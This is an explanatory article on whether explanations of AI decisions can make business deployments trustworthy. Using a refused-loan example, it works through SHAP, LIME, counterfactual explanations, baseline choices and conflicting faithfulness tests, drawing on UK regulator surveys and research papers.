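# Can explanations of AI decisions make business deployments trustworthy?

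## What is the black-box problem for a business that uses AI?

In computing, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. Many of the artificial intelligence (AI) models that businesses use are black boxes. A bank can see an applicant's answers on a form and the score the model returned, but it often cannot explain well how the answers led to the score. The black-box problem is the difficulty this creates for everyone who has to act on the output, check it, defend it or live with its consequences.

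The black-box problem arose as AI improved. Early AI programs followed logical rules that people could read, but they were limited. Modern models learn patterns from large amounts of data and perform far better, but they store what they learn in a form that means little to a human reader. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, began funding methods for explaining such models. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, say "explainable AI" became a formal field with that programme. They also think the field has mostly failed to meet its goals, partly because its researchers never agreed on whom the explanations were for.

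### One refused loan

Suppose a lender's model gives a low score to an application for a £10,000 loan, and the lender refuses it. Four people may want an explanation of why the model produced that score, and the same explanation is unlikely to satisfy all of them.

- The applicant asks "why me?", and then what to change before applying again. The model's mathematics is no help with either. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, suggest that a layperson may get more from hearing that a 15% lower debt would have led to approval.
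- The loan officer, who can override the model, asks whether to do so this time. That depends on whether the file contains something the model takes no account of, and on how often the model goes wrong with applicants like this one.
- The validator is a specialist, independent of the people who built the model, who checks that it works as intended and within known limits. To a validator one refusal is at most a symptom. The question is whether the model is sound for the whole range of applicants, including next year's.
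- The regulator asks whether the refusal was lawful and whether the lender can show it. A model that treats one group of people worse than another, without anyone at the lender noticing, is the standard worry.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which identify the inputs behind one particular output, from global explanations, which describe how the model behaves in general. They match local explanations mainly with customers, and global ones with developers, validators and regulators. The loan officer doesn't fit neatly into either group, because deciding whether to override the model requires some of both kinds of explanation.

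More detail does not always make a better explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once, so most readers would not understand a complete technical description of a large model. In October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and bad practice with AI. According to *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), an account of that document by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail. It wants customers to know when a firm is using AI, what part the AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. This information is useful to the refused applicant, but it does not explain why they were refused.

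### Why the business cannot see inside

A model can be opaque because it is too complex to follow, because its owner keeps it secret, or because the business rents it from someone else. One system can have all three problems, but they are worth separating because they have different remedies.

Opacity that comes from complexity is the hardest to remove. A simple statistical model such as a linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone who has the weights can work through a decision by hand. A deep neural network passes the inputs through many layers of calculation, and the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Someone who had all of them still wouldn't know why the model gave a particular answer, so this kind of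 opacity affects developers as well as customers.

Secrecy is different, because someone may understand the system perfectly well. A ten-rule scorecard is a black box to every applicant if the lender will not publish it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that companies that license out their models may be reluctant, for commercial reasons, to explain how the models work or how they were trained. Such reluctance hinders independent validation.

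A business that uses an AI system is called the deployer, and the company that develops or supplies it is the provider. A deployer that rents a model typically sends data to the provider's system and receives answers. It did not choose the training data, employs nobody who built the model, and may have little say over when the provider changes it. Few firms can avoid renting large language models, since most lack the money and computing power to develop their own. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey of 628 firms, vendors and regulators, 63% of the financial firms ran internal workflows on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other businesses adapt to their own tasks.

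A disclosure rule or a contract can deal with secrecy, and a provider can choose to give a deployer more access, but none of these makes a complex model easy to understand. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, yet Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that it is still hard to predict how such a model will behave or where its abilities end.

Whether a model is a black box also depends on who is trying to understand it. Afroogh and colleagues describe a model that is opaque to its developers because they cannot interpret the computation, to experts in the subject because they cannot find a scientific rationale in it, and to ordinary users because it makes no intuitive sense to them. A model might be clear to one of these groups and opaque to another. Explainability is also a matter of degree. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept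 the answer "yes, to a certain extent", as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues put it.

### Scoring models and language models

Businesses run into the problem with two rather different kinds of system.

A scoring model works on tabular data, with a row for each applicant and a column for each fact, such as income, debt or years at an address. It returns a number, such as the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Gradient boosting was the most common type of AI model in the Bank of England and FCA's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), at 32% of reported uses. It combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. A person can easily read one tree, but not the sum of hundreds. Still, the model has a fixed number of named inputs, so it at least makes sense to ask how much income affected the score.

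A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates probabilities for the possible next tokens and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Its input is a passage of text that may run to thousands of words, with no columns to which an explanation could assign importance. Unlike a scoring model, a language model can also write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not correspond to what produced it.

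Many businesses now connect language models to other software so that the models can take actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or issuing a refund. These systems are called agents. A business that uses an agent has to account for a sequence of steps, and a mistake in an early step can affect the later ones.

The balance between the two kinds has shifted quickly. Foundation models made up 17% of reported AI uses in the 2024 survey. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) made up 56% of reported systems in the next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The two categories are not identical, but the increase is far too large for that to explain it. Agents have spread too, and 80% of respondents had deployed them.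 These agents mostly recommend an action and leave the decision to a person, and only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. An agent acting alone is therefore unlikely to have refused the loan, at least at the British firms that responded.

### Explainability, interpretability, faithfulness and plausibility

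Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" to mean the extent to which people can explain a model's output to a person, and "interpretability" to mean the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings. On their account, an interpretable model is also explainable, because anyone can trace a decision through it. A model may still be explainable to a degree without being interpretable, if someone can describe its behaviour well enough to say why it refused a loan.

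Other bodies use the words differently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, reverses them, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out. It uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did so and what the decision means to the user. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, uses "explainability" for how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which covers some of both. These differences can mislead buyers. If a vendor promises "interpretability" in NIST's sense, it is promising output that is meaningful to the user, but a buyer who reads the word in the Financial Stability Institute's sense will expect to see how the model works. The sections below follow the Institute's usage.

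An explanation can also be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what determined the model's output, and its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to the person reading it. If the lender tells the refused applicant that the debt was too high, when the refusal was actually due to the applicant's postcode, the explanation is plausible, because lenders do worry about debt, but unfaithful. An accurate report that the score fell because the applicant submitted the form at three in the morning would be faithful but implausible, since most people would find that an absurd reason to refuse credit. The validator would still find it more valuable than the first explanation, because it exposes a possible fault in the model.

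Afroogh and colleagues argue that some shortfall is unavoidable when a second, simpler model supplies the explanation, because if the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would not have been a black box. They are right that the explanation will be incomplete, but it can omit a great deal without saying anything false. The lender needs to know whether the omitted part would change anyone's mind about the refusal. That is hard to establish because there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this limitation alongside the risk of misleading explanations that look plausible.

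### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude, which Afroogh and colleagues define as psychological confidence in a system, based on understanding, familiarity or apparent competence. A system is trustworthy if it merits that confidence, but the loan officer may trust a bad model or distrust a good one.

An explanation changes what its reader believes but does not change the model. If the officer reads "refused because of high debt" and finds it sensible, the officer's confidence will probably rise even if the explanation is unfaithful, and the model will go on making the same mistakes at the same rate. This matters because DARPA's programme, as Afroogh and colleagues read it, took users' trust as its main objective. By that standard, an explanation that reassures users about a defective model is a success, even though a faithful one ought to make them trust the model less.

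A system can also deserve trust even when nobody can explain it. Afroogh and colleagues use "reliance" to mean depending on a system in practice because it performs consistently and people can verify its outputs, whether or not they understand how it works. A lender that has compared its model's predictions with actual repayments for years, across different groups of borrowers, has grounds for relying on it. The FCA appears to share this view to some extent. Lewis Silkin reports that the regulator criticised firms for focusing only on how a model works when they should be demonstrating good outcomes.

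However, outcomes reflect only the conditions in which the lender has used the model so far, and a model can be right for a reason that will stop holding when economic conditions change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues relay a warning from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that unwarranted or unlawful patterns, such as the underpricing of risk, may go undetected in models that nobody can explain. A faithful explanation could reveal such a pattern before losses make it apparent, and it would then be evidence about trustworthiness, just as test results are.

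### How well firms understand the AI they use

The best evidence comes from regulators' surveys of British financial firms. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, which received 118 responses, 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to use it said they had only a "partial understanding" of the technologies involved, while 34% reported a "complete understanding". The Bank attributed the lack of complete understanding largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than the ones they had built. Explanation tools had evidently not solved the problem, since 81% of firms already using AI employed some explanation method.

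The 2026 edition had 196 respondents and shows the same divide more sharply. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal briefing on the same results, reports that 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts for third-party systems they rated highly material, meaning important to the business or its customers. Third-party products made up 39% of all reported systems and 53% of the highly material ones, so firms depend more on outside suppliers where errors would do the most harm.

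The two editions are not comparable enough to show a trend. Legal 500 cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and most of the detailed 2026 findings come from 105 firms that completed the full survey. The measures also differ, because firms rated their own understanding in 2024, while the 2026 figures concern what firms relied on. Both are self-reports, and a firm that wrongly believes it understands its model will give a reassuring answer, so I suspect the true picture is somewhat worse than the published one.

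Regulators outside Britain also worry about opacity. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 56% of financial regulators named model opacity and lack of explainability as a top risk. Regulators most often placed primary responsibility for AI on the regulated financial institution (38%), but only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors agreed. A supervisor may therefore hold a lender responsible for a refused loan even if the lender rents the model and only partly understands it.

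Many banks seem willing to give up explainability for better results. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in which 63% said they would use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. This is weaker evidence than the regulators' surveys because SAS and Microsoft, which sell software to banks, produced the research with FT Longitude. The question was also hypothetical and based on the assumption that a bank must give up explainability to get better results.

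## How do the standard methods explain a model's decision?

The standard tools for explaining a scoring model are post-hoc, meaning they explain a decision after the model has made it, because the model itself is too complex to read. A separate program runs the model many times on altered versions of the applicant's data and records how the score changes. In their general form, these tools only send inputs and read outputs, so a lender can use them on a neural network, hundreds of combined decision trees or a vendor's model.

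Two of the best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, give each input (or "feature"), such as income or debt, a number for its share in the score. These numbers are called feature attributions. A counterfactual explanation instead states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that British financial firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey used SHAP and measures of feature importance more than other methods.

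### A model with two inputs

Suppose the lender that refused the £10,000 loan has a model small enough to check by hand. D is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 otherwise. H is 1 if the applicant has a short credit history and 0 otherwise. The risk score is

f = 10 + 20D + 10H + 30DH

and the lender refuses anyone who scores 35 or more. There are only four kinds of applicant.

| | Long history (H = 0) | Short history (H = 1) |
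|---|---|---|
| Low debt (D = 0) | 10, approved | 20, approved |
| High debt (D = 1) | 30, approved | 70, refused |

The refused applicant has high debt and a short history, and scores 70. High debt alone adds 20 points and a short history alone adds 10, but having both adds a further 30, which statisticians call an interaction. The model doesn't determine how many of those 30 points are due to debt, so an explanation method that gives each input a number needs a rule for dividing them.

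### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each adds when they join. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

Most scoring models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with a value from a baseline, the reference case or population against which it measures each input's effect. In this example, the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, who scores 10. The software replaces this applicant's values with the refused applicant's, one input at a time, in every possible order.

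- If debt changes first, the score goes from 10 to 30, so debt adds 20. History then takes it from 30 to 70 and adds 40.
- If history changes first, the score goes from 10 to 20, so history adds 10. Debt then takes it from 20 to 70 and adds 50.

An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over the orders, which is 35 points for debt and 25 for history. These add up to 60, the gap between 10 and 70. Each input gets its own points plus half of the interaction.

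For a model with M inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. In the loan example, v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score from adding input i to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each share is one half.

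Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and gave a mathematical argument for it. They showed that, among methods that explain a score as a reference value plus one number per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the actual score. An absent input must get zero. If a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's number must not fall.

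This result makes SHAP the one correct answer only for a given v, and v depends on how the software fills in absent inputs. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that researchers had filled them in several ways with very different results, and concluded that the uniqueness result was meaningless in practice. That is a little harsh, because the theorem does rule out other ways of dividing the points once someone has chosen v, though it doesn't help anyone choose v.

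### The choice of baseline

The same model and applicant can be compared with a different baseline, someone with high debt and a long history, who scores 30. The refused applicant also has high debt, so switching that input doesn't change the score, whichever input is switched first. Switching history raises the score from 30 to 70, so the Shapley values are now 0 for debt and 40 for history.

Both calculations are correct. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) treat every attribution as the answer to a contrastive question, here why this applicant's score differs from the reference applicant's. If the reference applicant also has high debt, debt cannot be part of the answer. A lender could have good reason to choose this baseline, for instance if most customers it approves have high debt and a long history.

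So an explanation can give debt a contribution of 0 even when less debt would have got the applicant the loan. With low debt, the applicant would have scored 20, and the lender would have approved the application.

Software often compares the applicant with a whole population instead of one person. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, the reference score is the model's average output. Suppose the lender has 100 applicants: 60 with neither problem, 20 with high debt only, 10 with a short history only and 10 with both. Their average score is 21. Merrick and Taly show that an attribution against a population is the average of the attributions against its members, if the software fills in absent inputs from those members' data regardless of the applicant's other values. In this example, debt accounts for 26 points and history for 23, which add up to the 49-point difference between the average score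 of 21 and the applicant's score of 70.

Yet none of the 100 applicants scores 21, since the only possible scores are 10, 20, 30 and 70. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the general objection that the average may not correspond to any case that could exist. An applicant who asks why they were rejected is probably comparing themselves with a real, successful applicant.

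Another common baseline sets every input to zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes baseline attributions as simple but a suitable baseline as difficult to choose. On a loan form, for example, the all-zero baseline is an applicant with no income and an age of zero. The lender or the vendor has to choose a baseline, even if only by accepting the software's default, and the reader of the explanation may never learn of the choice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Although the wording is clear and friendly, the customer cannot know what the percentages mean because the insurer gives no point of comparison.

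### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near any one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed fitting a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near that case and reading the explanation from the simple model. The procedure has four steps.

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's data by removing or changing some of the inputs at random.
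2. Run the original model on each copy and keep the score.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the real applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model g to the weighted scores, usually with a limit on the number of inputs it may use, and report its coefficients.

Fitting g means choosing the coefficients that make the following sum as small as possible, where z stands for an altered copy:

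Σ_z weight(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

The loan example has only four possible applicants, so LIME doesn't need random sampling. Suppose the neighbourhood is so narrow that the person with neither problem, who differs from the refused applicant in both inputs, has no weight. The linear model that fits the other three scores exactly is g = −20 + 50D + 40H, so LIME assigns 50 to debt and 40 to history. This formula gives the ignored applicant a score of −20, but the true score is 10.

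Widening the neighbourhood changes LIME's coefficients. They are 35 and 25 if all four applicants count equally, and about 42 and 32 if distance² is the number of inputs that differ and σ is 1. The width therefore affects LIME much as the baseline affects SHAP, and someone has to choose each of them.

The two methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make a regression like LIME's return Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. It gives the applicant and the baseline infinite weight, so the fitted model must match their scores exactly, which in the loan example are 10 and 70. It gives the other two applicants equal weight, which produces 35 and 25 again.

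Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no faithful linear explanation may exist. They suggest measuring how closely the linear explanation matches the model and showing the user the result. In one of their examples, a text classifier that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right 94% of the time on test data, so a validator who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to worry. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the messages with that word were in the atheism group.

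### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining a decision by stating what would have had to be different for the model to reach another one. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The researchers wanted explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and argued that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic.

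To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered applicant x′ who is close to the real applicant x and gets a target score y′. It looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the target, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant. The program raises λ, which controls how much the target matters, until the score is close enough to the target. The distance d is the sum of the changes to the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies (its median absolute deviation). Without such scaling, a one-pound change in income would count as much as a one-year change in age.

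Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to show how much the distance measure matters. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With an unadjusted distance, the search returned impossible values, such as a race of 0.3 when the data allowed only 0 or 1. After they restricted race to those two values, it returned impossible grade averages, including −1.6. With the adjusted distance and the restriction on race, it changed the exam score and left earlier grades the same. For the Black students in the sample, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race.

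In the loan example, the search finds two counterfactuals. Removing the high debt lowers the score to 20, and replacing the short history with a long one lowers it to 30. Either change is enough for approval. Making both changes also works, but Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, would not count that as an explanation. They require a set of inputs whose change reverses the decision, and no smaller part of that set can be enough to reverse it.

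The lender must still choose which of the two to report. Reporting the debt is probably more useful to the applicant, who may be able to pay some of it off but can only wait for a credit history to lengthen. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals in many cases, because the mathematically nearest one may involve something the person cannot change.

### What the applicant can conclude

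| Explanation | High debt | Short history | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline with neither problem | 35 | 25 | What accounts for the 60 points between this applicant and someone with neither problem? |
| Shapley values, baseline with high debt only | 0 | 40 | What accounts for the 40 points between this applicant and someone who also has high debt? |
| Shapley values, baseline of all 100 applicants | 26 | 23 | What accounts for the 49 points between this applicant and the average? |
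| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | 50 | 40 | How does the score change close to this applicant? |
| Counterfactual | Remove it: 20, approved | Remove it: 30, approved | What single change would have got the loan? |

Every entry in the table is correct, but a reader can still draw a false conclusion from any row that contains Shapley values. Suppose the applicant learns that debt contributed 35 of the 70 points. They would naturally infer that clearing the debt would leave a score of 35, which is still a refusal, and that a longer history would leave 45. They would then think they had to fix both problems, when fixing either would be enough. This mistakes an input's share of the score for the effect of changing that input. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains that SHAP values reliably show the effect of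 changing an input only when a model is additive, meaning that each input adds its own amount regardless of the others. The 30DH term makes the loan model non-additive.

Attributions also don't depend on the lender's cutoff. If the lender refused everyone who scored 25 or more, every attribution in the table would stay the same, but a longer history alone would no longer be enough to get the loan, because it leaves a score of 30. Clearing the debt would be the only single change that still worked, even though debt has an attribution of 0 against the high-debt baseline. Fernández-Loría and colleagues conclude that explaining a score and explaining a decision are different tasks. They add that a real decision may depend on more than the score, since a lender may accept a risky borrower at a high enough interest rate.

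This makes counterfactuals the better choice for an applicant who wants to know what to do, but a counterfactual holds only if everything else stays the same. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who learns that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She saves $5,000 a year out of a higher salary and applies again at 34. Her age and income have also changed, so the original statement does not cover her new situation. They propose that lenders state the conditions under which their advice holds. In one example using German credit data, advice to build up savings holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account.

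A validator needs to understand how the model behaves across many applicants. A counterfactual for one applicant shows one set of changes that would reverse the decision, but little about the rest of the model. Attributions for thousands of applicants can show which inputs the model relies on most.

### Summaries of the whole model

Some methods describe the model's general behaviour directly. To calculate permutation importance, an analyst shuffles the values of one input, such as debt, among the applicants and measures how much less accurate the predictions become. A large drop means the model relies heavily on that input.

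A partial dependence plot shows how the average score changes as one input changes for everyone. The average score would be 12 if all 100 applicants had low debt and 38 if they all had high debt. These averages hide the interaction, in which high debt adds 20 points for the 80 applicants with a long history and 50 points for the other 20. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention a variant, the individual conditional expectation plot, that draws a separate line for each applicant and would show the two groups.

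### From two inputs to hundreds

An exact Shapley calculation needs a value of v for every possible group of inputs. Two inputs make four groups, 20 make just over a million and 30 make more than a billion. Kernel SHAP has the same difficulty if it uses every group. Some kinds of model have shortcuts. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the input's distance from its average.

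Otherwise the software estimates the attributions. One method switches the inputs from the baseline's values to the applicant's in a random order, records how much each switch changes the model's output, and averages the results over many orders. Merrick and Taly point out that such estimates have a margin of error, which grows when the software also uses a small sample to represent the population. They note that existing tools did not report this error, and they recommend publishing confidence intervals with the attributions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies random sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results too. With either method, two runs on the same applicant can therefore give somewhat different numbers.

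Explaining a single refusal rarely takes too long. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a 2016 laptop to explain one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. At three seconds each, though, explaining a million past decisions would take a validator about five weeks on the same laptop.

Correlated inputs cause a problem that faster computers do not solve. Older applicants tend to have longer work histories, for example. If the software fills in each missing input without regard to the others, it will sometimes run the model on a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model never learned from such people, so its scores for them may mean very little, but they still affect the explanation. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) calls the results of this approach interventional Shapley values. To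 calculate conditional Shapley values instead, the software fills in missing inputs using only people who share the applicant's known values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional approach but offered the assumption of independent inputs as a simplification. Günther and colleagues describe the interventional version as the common one today.

The choice between interventional and conditional values can change the main reason given for a refusal. For the 100 applicants above, the interventional values are 26 for debt and 23 for history. The conditional values are about 23.7 for debt and 25.3 for history, which puts history first. This happens because half of the people with a short history also have high debt, while only a third of those with high debt have a short history. Learning that someone has a short history therefore raises the expected score slightly more than learning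 that they have high debt.

Conditional values can give credit to an input that the model does not use. Merrick and Taly describe a removal company whose hiring model recommends every man and no women, and ignores lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between sex and lifting ability, because all the good lifters in the company's data are men. Interventional Kernel SHAP gives all the credit to sex. A validator looking for discrimination would want the interventional result, even though the method uses some unrealistic applicants. Conditional values would suit someone who wanted to know which facts about a person help to predict the score, whether or not the model uses them.

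Finding the nearest counterfactual can be extremely hard, even though the lender can check a proposed one by running the model once. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the mathematical results and reports that the problem is "NP-hard" for common neural networks and for sums of decision trees, which gradient boosting produces. Nobody knows an efficient method that always works for such problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The nearest counterfactual is easy to find for a single decision tree and for a monotonic model, in which raising a given input can only move the score in one direction.

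Artelt and colleagues also proved that, under the usual assumptions of computer science, no efficient method can guarantee a counterfactual even roughly as good as the best one for neural networks and sums of trees with yes-or-no inputs. These results concern the worst case and don't cover continuous inputs such as income. In practice, programs use search methods that carry no guarantee but often find useful counterfactuals. Artelt and colleagues think it may be reasonable to aim for a good counterfactual instead of the best one.

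A lender that tells a refused applicant "you would have got the loan with £5,000 less debt" can verify the claim by running the model. But £2,000 less might also have been enough, and the applicant could lose money over the difference. Unless the model is of a kind that makes the smallest change easy to find, the lender may be unable to promise that it has found it.

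## Can an explanation be convincing and wrong about the model?

An explanation can be convincing and still misdescribe the model, and readers usually have no way to tell. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility and faithfulness from utility, or whether an explanation helps people with the task they wanted it for. Sun warns that relying on a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can make people too confident in the model or lead them to misunderstand why it went wrong.

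A reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible by comparing it with what they already know, but they can't judge whether it is faithful to the model because they don't have the model to compare it with.

The refused applicant in the previous section scored 70, which SHAP split into a reference score of 10, 35 points for high debt and 25 for a short credit history. A second lender might use a simpler model, g = 10 + 35D + 25H, in which debt and credit history don't interact. This model also gives the applicant 70, and SHAP again assigns 35 points to debt and 25 to history. Both lenders refuse anyone who scores 35 or more. Clearing the debt would lower the score to 20 at the first lender, enough to get the loan, but only to 35 at the second, which would refuse the applicant again. The applicant would need different advice for each lender, even though the two explanations are identical.

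The numbers are correct in both cases, so any mistake is in what the applicant concludes from them. Anyone testing faithfulness therefore has to decide which conclusions an explanation should support.

### How researchers test faithfulness

There is no separate record of a model's reasons to compare with an explanation, so testers change the person's data and see whether the score changes as the explanation implies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight such tests, including infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for person x, and a higher score means more support for the decision being explained.

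Infidelity applies to explanations that give each input a number. The tester changes the inputs by some amount I and uses the attributions φ to predict how far the score will drop. The prediction, φ·I, is each attribution multiplied by the change in that input, all added together. The tester compares it with the actual drop, squares the error and averages over many changes:

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

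A low result is good. The other two tests apply to a short list of reasons, R, such as the two inputs with the highest attributions:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the tester removes everything except the listed reasons. The score will hardly fall if those reasons are enough to support the decision, so a low figure is good. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when the tester removes the listed reasons instead. A high figure is good here, because the score should fall a long way if the decision depended on them.

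Researchers devised sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text, where removing a reason means deleting words. On a loan form, the tester can't simply delete an applicant's income or debt and has to replace it with another value. The tests of SHAP therefore share two of SHAP's own problems. Their results depend on the choice of baseline, and the score may drop because the altered applicant is unrealistic, even if the removed reason was unimportant.

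### When the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these three tests can contradict one another. They built a small model with four yes-or-no inputs. The person in their example has four "yes" inputs and scores 20, while someone with four "no" inputs scores 0. Switching one of the person's inputs to "no" lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the input. The table shows how three possible explanations of the score of 20 do on the tests.

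| Explanation | Attributions to inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Two main reasons | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on a different test. A has a perfect infidelity of zero because its numbers exactly match the effect of removing each input on its own, but it comes last on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. B is best on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness.

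The conflict arises because the inputs work together. Someone with only inputs 1 and 2 scores just 1. This low score counts against A in the sufficiency test, since A's two main reasons cannot support the decision by themselves. It also counts in favour of C in the comprehensiveness test, because it shows that removing inputs 3 and 4 eliminates almost the whole score. Even so, changing an input from "no" to "yes" never lowers the model's score.

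The researchers built this model to make the point, so it shows that the tests can conflict but not how often they do. Earlier studies they cite suggest the problem arises in practice. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability checks from psychology to tests of image explanations and found that the tests did not measure the same thing. In 2025, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some fidelity tests were too unreliable for real use.

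### What a test has to specify

On Shanklin and colleagues' account, anyone who designs a test of faithfulness has to make three choices:

- **Comparisons.** Which altered versions of the person's data will the tester run through the model?
- **Assessment.** What response from the model would count in the explanation's favour?
- **Aggregation.** How will the tester combine the results of all the comparisons into one figure?

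In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is 𝒜[ℓ(ω; s)], where ω is a comparison from the chosen set, ℓ is the assessment of the model's response to it, and 𝒜 is the rule for combining the assessments. Most of the eight tests average the assessments, but faithfulness correlation instead calculates how closely the attributions track the changes in score.

The choice of comparisons alone can reverse which method looks more accurate. For the refused loan applicant, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gave 50 points to debt and 40 to history, while SHAP gave 35 and 25. If a tester removes one problem at a time, the score drops by 50 for debt or 40 for history, so LIME is exactly right and SHAP understates each drop by 15. If the tester removes both problems together, the score drops by 60, which matches SHAP's total, while LIME's total of 90 is 30 too high.

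Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" is an incomplete requirement. A lender that gives debt and history as its reasons might mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to justify it, and the form of the explanation doesn't show which. They reject the view that the tests all measure one quantity with different errors, because each test defines its own quantity. The table above supports them, since every figure in it is exact and more careful measurement would not make the tests agree more closely.

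Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the tests all define accuracy as agreement with the model's behaviour. This is less convincing, because their framework only includes tests that compare scores on altered inputs and leaves out tests that retrain the model without certain inputs. They limit their conclusion to the kinds of test they studied. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject this definition of accuracy.

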